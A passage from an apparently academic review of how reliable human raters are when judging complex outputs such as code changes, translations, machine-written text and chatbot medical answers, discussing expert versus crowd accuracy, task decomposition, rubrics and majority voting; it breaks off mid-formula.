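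When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last file. For the shipping bug, the detection rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The code was the same in both arrangements, so neither the bug's difficulty nor the size of the change can explain the drop for the discount bug. Reviewers probably had less attention left for the last file.

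Thirty of the 106 reviewers (28%) found neither bug. A few careless people don't seem to account for the misses, since reviewers who found the first bug often missed the second. When the discount bug came first, 59% of those who missed it also missed the shipping bug, compared with 56% of those who found it. When the shipping bug came first, 71% of those who missed it also missed the discount bug, compared with 58% of those who found it.

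Reviewers also seem to be poor judges of what affects them. After seeing the bugs explained, about three quarters said the position had not influenced whether they found them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar lack of self-awareness in people who compared unfamiliar texts. When the experimenter secretly swapped their preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. These preferences had no right answer, but the result is a reason not to rely on raters' own accounts of how they reached their verdicts.

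Evidence from real projects is less clear. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before accepting. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the small difference may reflect size as well as position. The odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7% for each extra file in the pull request.

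Files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later fix. Files in very small pull requests needed fixes more often, which seems to contradict Baum and colleagues' results. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. But developers may also make small changes mostly to files already prone to bugs, and a later bug fix doesn't prove that the reviewer missed anything. Baum and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of reviewers' accuracy, because the researchers knew which bugs were present.

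### Forms of complexity that lack a clear test

Size is the only form of complexity that these experiments clearly link to lower accuracy, and the cause may be that raters put in less effort. Raters also do worse when outputs are persuasive or a bug comes late in the list, but neither makes the judgement more complex.

One of these is mixing several purposes together. Di Biase and colleagues tested this while keeping the amount of code the same in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018). They asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small computer game, with three planted bugs. Half of the reviewers received a single pull request that combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code. The others received the same code as two separate pull requests. The paper reports that separating the changes led to fewer false alarms, where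 reviewers criticise sound code. Mixing purposes can therefore lower accuracy, but here it made reviewers too suspicious, whereas the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues were too trusting. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed all but large effects on the number of bugs found.

For judgements that involve many criteria, the evidence is mostly descriptive. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed chatbots' answers on increasingly demanding tasks over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how an answer looked and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. This is consistent with complexity pushing raters towards shortcuts, but the rating forms also changed between rounds, so either change could have caused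 the shift.

It is easier to show that reviewers need outside knowledge than to measure how that need affects their accuracy. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 comments on pull requests written by AI coding agents. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something elsewhere in the project, such as an existing function that the agent could have used. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project, and the pattern was similar for pull requests written by people. Reviewers in larger projects evidently draw more on knowledge from outside the change. But the comments can't show how often a reviewer approved a bad change because they lacked that knowledge.

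The same problem affects much of the research on how people review AI-written code. The studies that Farrag surveys measure whether reviewers accept agents' pull requests, how much they discuss them and what they comment on. Several find that reviewers accept larger changes less often. This could mean reviewers become more cautious as changes grow, or that agents make more mistakes in large changes and reviewers notice them. To find out which, researchers would have to check both accepted and rejected changes for bugs, independently of the reviewers' decisions.

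## Whether experts hold up where crowd workers fail

Many of the poor ratings so far came from crowd workers, who have reasons to hurry and often don't know the subject. If reliability declines on complex tasks mainly among crowd workers, researchers could solve the problem by hiring more skilled raters. The results for skilled raters are mixed. English teachers often disagreed about short stories, while professional developers mostly agreed about patches. A proper comparison needs crowd workers and experts to judge the same items.

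### Professional translators and the crowd

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made this comparison with entries to a 2020 machine translation competition. They used 1,418 segments of news (one or more sentences each) translated from English into German, and 2,000 translated from Chinese into English. For each direction they chose ten translations, including three by people for German and two for English. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the rest of the document in view.

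A separate group of professionals marked errors instead. They highlighted up to five per segment and gave each a category and a severity. Errors add points to a segment's score, so lower scores are better. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor one adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors scores 25.

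Suppose the source sentence is "The factory will close in June." Translation A means that the factory might close, which is one major error and adds 5 penalty points. Translation B gets the meaning right but has three awkward phrases and the wrong style of quotation mark, which add 3 × 1 + 0.1 = 3.1 points. B scores better, although it has four errors and A has one. If a major error added only 3 points, A would narrowly win. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. Scores also depend on how raters judge severity. If one of three raters called A's error minor, A's average penalty would fall to (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7.

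The table shows the scores for the human translations and some of the machine ones, with each version's rank out of ten.

| Version | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, first human | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Chinese–English, second human | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Chinese–English, crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
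| English–German, first human | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| English–German, second human | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| English–German, reworded human | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| English–German, best machine | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine one. Among the translations from Chinese, the crowd preferred one machine translation to both human ones. It also ranked two machine translations above the "reworded" German version, which linguists had made by rephrasing an existing human translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because such translations are easy to check.

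Crowd workers also gave higher scores than professionals, as one would expect if they missed errors in fluent text. They rated all ten Chinese–English versions between 4.83 and 5.11, while professionals using the same scale rated them between 3.89 and 4.34.

But the crowd did well on English–German. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and the crowd put 41 of them in the same order as the error marking. For Chinese–English it matched only 27, when guessing would match 22 or 23. Professionals using the 0–6 scale matched 44 pairs in each direction. Chinese–English was the harder direction, judging by the number of errors, and its versions were also closer in quality. The crowd's poor result there fits the idea that untrained raters can judge easy comparisons but become unreliable on harder ones.

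The professionals had some advantages besides their skill. Three of them scored each segment, while only one crowd worker did, and each professional scored all ten versions of a document, which cancels out differences in strictness. This could make their rankings steadier, but it can't explain why the crowd's marks were so much higher. There is also no answer key, since a human translation isn't better by definition. The best evidence for the professionals' ranking is that two separate groups, working in different ways, produced nearly the same ranking.

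Qualifications alone do not guarantee reliable ratings, as the competition's official results show. Its English–German raters were researchers and translators, yet they ranked the reworded human translation last, and their ranking matched the error marking on only 29 of the 45 pairs, fewer than the crowd's did. They had scored different documents for different systems, and the organisers got fewer than one usable rating for every two segments.

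Professionals were also much less consistent about single segments than about whole systems. The segment-level correlation between their 0–6 scores and the error points was only about 0.5 (Kendall's tau). Of the six professionals who marked errors for Chinese–English, the strictest gave 79% more points than the most lenient, despite similar workloads. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English between pairs of these error markers, but doesn't name the coefficient. So the expert ranking is good evidence about which system is better, but a single expert's score for a single sentence is not reliable.

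### Recognising machine-written text

Clark and colleagues' crowd workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, but Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that some people can identify machine-written text. They asked freelancers whether a person or a machine had written non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Each round had 30 human articles and 30 machine-written ones with the same titles.

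Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the machine-written articles but mislabelled about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written. Their accuracy was about 52%, barely above chance, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used the models for writing and editing identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human-written ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

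Experts and non-experts interpreted the same features differently. Non-experts took any unusual word as a sign of machine writing, while experts knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Experts also knew that machines write more grammatically than people, whereas non-experts expected the opposite.

Familiarity evidently matters, but the five were not typical of people who use these models. One had excelled in a pilot study, so Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and tested them on five hard articles. Five passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the first full set of 60. Because the experts qualified by doing well on that set, their scores on it overstate their accuracy, and the later rounds are a fairer test. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates.

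| Machine-written articles from | Average expert | Weakest expert | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the qualifying set) | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 75% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 88% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 88% | 58% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 83% | 48% | 0 |

Five experts judged whether articles were written by humans or machines, and their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. One expert's accuracy, however, fell sharply. When the articles came from o1-pro, a newer model, this expert took their contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught only 17% of the machine-written articles in that round, then none in the final one. The other four mostly stayed accurate because they relied on different clues.

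These results contradict the conclusion that people can't do the task, but the finding that most people do it badly still stands. They also show that an expert can do well on one model's writing and fail on a newer model's. The models in the study date from 2024, so someone who learned to recognize their writing might do worse with today's models.

### Texts that divide experts

An expert's advantage may also depend on the item being judged. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied text annotation in political science, where a rater decides whether a passage contains a certain idea. Thirteen language models, three doctoral students (the authors themselves) and 165 crowd workers applied the same written rules to texts from 14 published studies.

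For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues also recruited specialists with doctorates, two for a question about climate change as a security issue and three for one about fiscal policy. Each specialist judged 20 of 100 randomly sampled texts, the ten on which the models disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. This is 0 if all the models agree and close to 0.5 if they split seven to six.

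The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

Specialists agreed far more often than crowd workers on the first kind of text but had no such advantage on the second. They agreed no more often than the doctoral students on either kind. The difference between the groups seems to have come from careful reading rather than knowledge of the subject. With only five specialists and 20 texts in each column, small differences mean nothing, but the 33-point fall in the specialists' agreement is large.

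The method identifies contested items but doesn't show why people disagree about them. Agreement would fall if a passage had two reasonable readings, if the rules didn't cover it, or if its one right answer took a difficult inference that some models and some specialists miss. Nakamura and colleagues favour ambiguity in the texts and rules as the explanation, and they have some evidence for it. In another of the 14 studies, clearer rules raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. This suggests that vague rules lowered agreement in that task, but it doesn't show that the specialists disagreed for the same reason.

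The selection also exaggerates the contrast, since most texts fall between the two extremes. And agreement of 93% doesn't prove that the specialists were right, because three trained developers had agreed about each of the faulty SWE-bench problems.

### Doctors rating medical answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement was whether a chatbot's reply to a health question met one stated criterion, such as asking for missing information. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they answered yes 77% of the time, this rate of disagreement implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

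Other physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was badly phrased, but on only 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as for questions with no uncertainty (13.2%). Physicians can agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, but they have to guess what the patient meant when the question is unclear. Longer replies did not produce significantly more disagreement.

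This gives limited support to the view that faulty tasks cause much of the disagreement among experts, because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

Doctors agree better when the question is whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers that five language models had written to 200 clinical questions. Their average kappa was 0.61, and their alpha was 0.60. When the same physicians rated how difficult the questions were, alpha was only 0.21. (That is awkward for anyone who wants to measure task complexity by asking experts.)

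Psychiatrists did far worse on broader qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed descriptions of each score. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies, and a common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor.

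Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, with an alpha of −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

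Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that averaging their scores gives a number none of them would defend. The interviews make this convincing for that one quality. But the scale also contributed to the disagreement by leaving the psychiatrists to decide whether a reminder was necessary. A firm rule would probably have brought their scores closer together, though they might still have disagreed about whether the rule was good.

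The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from the mean, than about replies on attention deficit disorder, where the average was 0.46. The difference is modest, but it means they agreed less on the topic where mistakes matter more.

### Cost, supply and fatigue

Expert ratings cost more than crowd ratings, though not always prohibitively. The guidelines that Freitag and colleagues followed estimate that having three people mark errors costs about $1 per segment, but the cost varies widely. Freitag and colleagues calculated how many single ratings a system needs for its ranking to be close to the full study's: 951 for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. At the guidelines' price, that is roughly $320 and $1,240 per system. Harder material costs more because its scores vary more. Russell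 and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per judgement, so their nearly perfect five-person vote cost about $14 an article.

The supply of experts may be the tighter limit. Russell and colleagues found four suitable people among ten promising recruits, and could identify those four only because they knew the right answers. Without an answer key, a researcher has to rely on job titles or on agreement with other experts. Training novices is slow and doesn't always work. Imamovic and colleagues spent a semester teaching 24 linguistics students a complex scheme for labelling evaluative language, and the students still didn't reach high agreement. This may be partly because the texts were in English and none of the students was a native speaker. One senior linguist produced the study's gold standard, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed with it.

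Experts tire as well, but the direct evidence is poor. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that members of the public got better at spotting machine-written news over their first 15 to 20 items and worse after about 30. However, it also reports that 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements and that each person made at least five, which cannot both be true. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge human writing. Russell and colleagues' experts needed six to eight hours for 60 articles, but could spread the work over a week.

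Finally, an expert in one field may be close to a layperson in another. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) had three physicians compare two versions of software that simulates a patient. One of them, a gastroenterologist, rated the versions comparable in 22 of 41 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. The three physicians agreed much more on the other 19, partly because excluding one rater's undecided cases automatically removes many of the mismatches. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect.

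## Whether better task design restores reliability

Experts can't make up for a question that is vague or asks for too much at once. People who blame unreliable ratings on the task expect them to improve when researchers split a judgement into smaller ones, ask evaluators to identify specific errors instead of giving scores, or define the criteria better. Each of these changes has coincided with higher agreement between evaluators in at least one study, but it is much less clear whether accuracy also improved.

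### Checking a summary clause by clause

To judge whether a long summary is faithful, a rater has to check many statements against the source and then turn the results into one score. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, took the second step away from the rater. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each around 200 words long, with sources of several thousand words. Some raters scored each summary as a whole. Others saw one highlighted clause at a time and said whether the source supported it. The summary's score was then

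score = supported clauses / all clauses

Suppose three raters judge each clause of a ten-clause summary. Two reject only the fourth clause, and the other rejects the fourth and the seventh. Their scores are 90%, 90% and 80%, and the researcher can see that they disagree only about the seventh clause. If each rater had instead given the whole summary a single score, such as 90, 75 and 60, the scores would not show what they disagreed about.

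Splitting the task brought the raters' scores closer together. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For article summaries by systems that could not copy long phrases from the source, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

Some of this gain comes from averaging many verdicts, which partly cancels out random slips even if no single verdict is more reliable than before. A small spread is also weak evidence of reliability by itself, since raters who gave every summary an 80 would have no spread. Agreement on single clauses is more informative. The multi-rater kappa was 0.74 for the stories but only 0.53 for the articles, so raters still disagreed fairly often about whether an article supported a clause. The two methods also used different raters, and both ranked the systems in the same order.

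Krishna and colleagues tested raters' accuracy by swapping names or adding negations in 50 clauses and mixing them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, but nobody rated the same altered summaries as wholes, so the result doesn't show that splitting summaries into clauses made raters more accurate. Real errors may also be subtler than a negated sentence.

Raters still had to read the source when summaries were split into clauses. Accuracy stayed at 92% when the relevant source sentences were highlighted, even if the researchers had chosen them by hand, and most of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they still needed to read the whole source. The median time was 41 seconds per clause, and nearly two minutes for the first few clauses of a summary.

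Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge fewer clauses by recalculating the scores from a random half of the clauses each rater had already judged. The new scores ranked the summaries much as the full set did (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. With that increase, the spread for the stories would still be only about half that of the whole-summary scores, but most of the advantage over whole-summary scoring would disappear for the articles.

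Partial checking works worst when errors are rare. If a summary contains one false clause and each of three raters independently checks a random half of the clauses, there is a one in eight chance that nobody sees it. Krishna and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem for the systems of the time, which made plenty of errors, but it matters more for systems that make fewer.

### What local checks can miss

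A text can be misleading even if each sentence passes a check on its own. Suppose a newspaper reports that an engineer leaked a safety report, that her company dismissed her for it, and that she sued. A summary says, "The company dismissed the engineer. She leaked its safety report. She sued." The source supports each sentence, so the summary scores 100%. But a reader would think she leaked the report in revenge, when the company dismissed her for the leak.

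Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test set of misleading texts by having a language model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. One automatic evaluator they tested split each text into single facts and used GPT-4o mini to check them separately. It scored 50% on a measure of how well it told faithful texts from misleading ones, which is no better than guessing. The same model scored 64% when it judged each text as a whole. People might do better, especially if they see each clause in context, but they can't report a misleading order on a form where they can only mark whether the source supports a clause.

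The averaging formula also gives every clause the same weight. If a summary of a drug trial has nine correct clauses and one that wrongly says the drug was safe, it would score 90%. Weighting errors by severity, as Freitag and colleagues did for translations, can reduce this problem, but someone has to choose the weights.

A more recent experiment shows that the benefit of splitting depends on the quality being judged. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or by one of two language models. Three physicians judged each answer, both as a whole and by rating up to six sentences sampled from it. The table shows their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, with two figures for the sentence ratings because Bologna and colleagues scored them in two ways.

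| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The fall in agreement about relevance makes sense, because a sentence's relevance often depends on the sentences around it. Agreement about risks stayed low either way. To judge whether an answer leaves out a warning, a physician has to think of what it should have said, and looking at each sentence separately doesn't help with that.

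The gain for correctness is less impressive than it looks, because Randolph's kappa makes no allowance for raters who nearly always give the same answer. It bases chance agreement only on the number of possible answers. A kappa of about 0.9 here means the physicians' verdicts matched roughly 94% of the time. But when they rated sentences, the average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1, and two raters who each passed 97% of the answers at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The physicians may therefore have hardly agreed on which answers contained an error.

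Splitting also changed the results of the comparison. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had marked down the doctors' answers for being short, and that rating single sentences removed this bias. If so, splitting made the scores more accurate. However, a short answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is correct. Without an independent answer key, one can't tell which set of scores was fairer.

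Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating whole answers. Scores based on three sentences correlated at more than 0.8 with scores based on six, and Bologna and colleagues estimate that rating three sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer, without lowering agreement. They recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance.

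### Marking and correcting every error

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked raters to mark every untrue word or phrase in computer-written reports of basketball games, classify each error as one of six types and supply a correction. Three crowd workers marked each of 21 reports, which averaged 289 words. The researchers then combined the annotations, keeping the errors that a majority had marked.

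This identified 418 errors, about 20 per report. Agreement on the type of error was high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.79, but Thomson and Reiter calculated kappa after correcting labels that broke their guidelines, such as a wrong weekday labelled as a wrong word instead of a wrong name. Their published table, also based on the corrected data, counts how often all three raters marked the same error and gave it the same type. It leaves out 30 errors that were of rarer types or had no majority label.

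| Error | Number found | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 67% |
| Wrong name | 105 | 71% |
| Wrong word | 80 | 36% |
| Misleading in context | 19 | 37% |

A rater can look up a player's points in a table, but has to combine several facts to decide whether a team had a "strong" first half or whether a sentence wrongly implies that a player belonged to the other team. Agreement was much lower on errors that require combining facts, even with a careful procedure and selected raters.

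Most disagreements arose because one rater had marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter thought that rater had usually missed a real error. If the raters missed errors independently, the counts imply that each found about 89% of them and that roughly 15 real errors were left off the final list because only one rater noticed them. The true number is probably higher, since some errors are harder for everyone to see.

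The procedure is expensive and time-consuming. Three workers cost about $30 per report, and the researchers spent another 30 minutes on each report. When Thomson and Reiter marked the reports themselves, each took them 20 to 30 minutes, so three raters would need an hour or more in total. Workers were also hard to find. The entry test required them to find 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Of the 18 who tried it, ten made no effort, four others failed, and one passed but took no further work, which left three.

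Some problems remained after several pilot studies. If a report credits one player with another's points and rebounds, a rater can mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers, so the guidelines told raters to choose the reading with the fewest errors. Raters also disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" means two players or three. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because people who thought they knew a term didn't look it up. Since raters marked only false statements, a report that left out the final score could still count as error-free.

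Thomson and Reiter intended their expensive method as a standard for testing cheaper ones, not for everyone to use. A later competition, *Generation Challenges* (2021), took this approach, using errors marked by crowd workers to train and test automatic error finders.

### Clearer criteria

Raters still commonly give scores for qualities that they can't easily break into errors, and the obvious way to make those scores more reliable is a better rubric, the written description of what each score means. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) revised a rubric for judging simplified versions of difficult sentences. An earlier English study had used five levels that combined simplicity, preservation of meaning and fluency, which made it hard to score a sentence that was very simple but had lost half its meaning. The new rubric, which the researchers refined with GPT-4o and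 expert feedback, asked for a separate score from 0 to 100 for each quality.

Three German-speaking experts used it to grade 360 simplifications. Krippendorff's alpha for the total score was 0.75, compared with 0.32 in the English study. Korobeynikova and colleagues warn that the figures are "not directly comparable" because the datasets differed in size. The studies also used different languages, raters and methods of calculating the total.

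The separate scores make the improvement look smaller. Alpha was 0.78 for meaning but only 0.37 for simplicity and 0.38 for fluency. The total came out well partly because of how the researchers calculated it. If any of the three scores was below 25, the total was simply the lowest score. Otherwise it was

total = 0.4 × meaning + 0.4 × simplicity + 0.2 × fluency

The formula for the total score can hide disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts both give a simplification 0 for preserving the original meaning, but one gives it 40 for simplicity and the other gives it 90. Both totals are 0, despite the 50-point difference in simplicity. The meaning scores did include a cluster of zeros. The formula can also exaggerate disagreement. If simplicity is 90 and fluency is 100, raising the meaning score from 24 to 25 raises the total from 24 to 66.

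The revised rules in the study by Nakamura and colleagues more than doubled alpha on the same task, which is better evidence that clearer criteria help. But more detailed criteria aren't always clearer. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, two annotators checked 60 questions against narrowly defined categories. Agreement was only 28.6%, even when matches with the broader parent category counted. Random choice would have given 12.5%.

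### Training, time and a checklist

Researchers can also prepare raters better. In *LFQA-E* (2024), ten annotators followed written instructions to compare long answers to questions. They could start only after reaching 90% consistency on a subset. Their kappa was about 0.65, which would be about 77% raw agreement if the three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie) were equally common. No untrained group did the same work, so the effect of the training is unknown. The short training that Clark and colleagues gave crowd workers barely improved their accuracy. Even after three weeks of practice and feedback, the coders in the survey by Mei and colleagues reached only 73% agreement, although many of the questions were as factual as whether a paper says how many raters it used.

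Selecting raters may matter more than training them. Before their main study, Krishna and colleagues gave a clause-checking test to crowd workers with their platform's highest qualification and to freelancers with professional writing experience. The crowd workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, and the freelancers 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers had already split the task into yes/no questions about single clauses, so this is strong evidence that simple, clear questions don't make every rater reliable.

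None of these studies tested the effect of a time limit. Wen and colleagues gave every rater on their reading task three minutes, so their results can't show how much a longer limit would have helped. Ample time doesn't guarantee careful work, since Baum and colleagues' reviewers had no limit and still missed most of the bugs in large changes.

Elangovan and colleagues turned advice of this kind into a checklist of 35 questions, 16 of which concern consistency. Several ask whether the task is clear and simple enough:

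- Can experts follow the guidelines independently and agree?
- Can raters report an ambiguous instruction?
- Does each task ask only one question?

Other points on the checklist concern the raters, such as whether they take an entry exam and whether researchers include items with known answers in each batch. The checklist also advises researchers to check agreement item by item, since low agreement on an item may mean that it is complex.

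Elangovan and colleagues recommend a procedure from earlier research for finding ambiguities before the main study. Even a question as simple as whether a picture contains a dog doesn't settle whether a toy dog or a wolf counts. Workers first look for ambiguous cases like these, then the researchers decide some of them and add the decisions to the instructions as examples. But the instructions have to stay short enough to remember, because longer ones slow raters down and cause new mistakes.

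Researchers who use agreement to judge whether a revision has worked need a reasonably large trial. In an example that Elangovan and colleagues constructed, three raters judge each of six items. Changing one of the 18 labels lowers alpha from 0.70 to 0.24, but percentage agreement falls only from 94% to 89%. A change in alpha of that size after a small pilot could therefore come from a single labelling mistake.

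Most of the checklist is sensible, but Elangovan and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test whether following it makes ratings more accurate. Researchers also need judgement to apply it, because splitting every question into the smallest possible parts would probably have made the physicians' ratings of relevance worse.

### Whether researchers follow the advice

The survey by Mei and colleagues gives the best picture of current practice. About half of the papers did not include guidelines. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement. Only 6% described filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings, such as training or a pilot study. Papers that used human ratings to validate LLM judges were not obviously better documented than the rest.

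No paper used a power analysis to calculate, before collecting ratings, how many items it needed to detect a difference of a given size. The median sample was 170 items. Suppose raters truly prefer one system 60% of the time. With 170 independent comparisons, a standard significance test would still fail to detect that preference in about a quarter of studies, however well the raters did their work.

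Some researchers will have taken these steps without reporting them, but Mei and colleagues also counted any mention of a practice, whether or not it was adequate. Reporting of agreement between raters may have improved. In an earlier survey, Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers that had people evaluate long summaries. Of these, 33 used several raters per summary and only 12 reported agreement, so at most 36% of the papers with several raters reported it. The figure in the newer survey was 51%, though the two surveys covered different kinds of text.

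Researchers outside language technology also use formats that the checklist warns against. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 19 medical journal papers in which people evaluated ChatGPT and found that nine used rating scales to measure whether answers were correct or complete. The checklist recommends verifying individual facts instead.

Researchers have seldom properly tested whether poor task design causes low agreement between raters, though this is a plausible explanation when a study used no guidelines and no screening. A good test would randomly assign raters to an ordinary design or an improved one, give both groups the same complex items, and compare their judgements with known correct answers. Bologna and colleagues compared two designs on the same answers but had no independent answer key. Krishna and colleagues planted known errors but didn't ask anyone to find them by rating whole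 summaries.

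## What a pooled human label is worth when raters disagree or err

Researchers who pool several ratings into one label usually treat that label as the gold standard. Pooling is meant to cancel out mistakes, but whether it does depends on why the ratings differ.

Suppose 60% of possible raters would accept a certain code summary as accurate and 40% would reject it. The split could be random error, if the summary is accurate and the 40% misread it or lost concentration. It could be shared error, if the summary is wrong in a way that's easy to miss and the 60% missed it. Or it could be a legitimate difference, if everyone understood the summary but the 40% expect more detail than the rest do.

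The ratings would look the same in every case, so a large panel would always accept the summary. Its verdict would be correct if the 40% had made careless mistakes, but wrong if the 60% had been misled. If the two groups had different standards, the verdict would reflect only the majority's. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that random errors change when the labelling is repeated but systematic errors don't, and that measures of agreement weren't designed to detect systematic errors.

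### Random error and the majority vote

The case for pooling goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority's accuracy then rises towards 100% as the group grows.

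With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability p, the majority's accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For raters who are right 90% of the time, this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. The table also shows less accurate raters.

| Each rater's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
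| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

Going from one rater to three removes 72% of the errors when raters are right 90% of the time, but only 12% when they are right 60% of the time. It takes about 40 raters with 60% accuracy to match one rater with 90% accuracy. When raters are right less than half the time, each added pair makes the pooled label less accurate. If complexity lowers individual accuracy, pooling helps least on complex tasks, where researchers most need it.

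### How errors hide a difference between systems

Researchers often care less about single labels than about which of two systems is better. Random errors don't reverse that comparison on average, provided that raters do better than chance, but they shrink the difference. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relation for any judge, human or machine, who accepts or rejects outputs one at a time:

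measured gap = (share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted) × true gap

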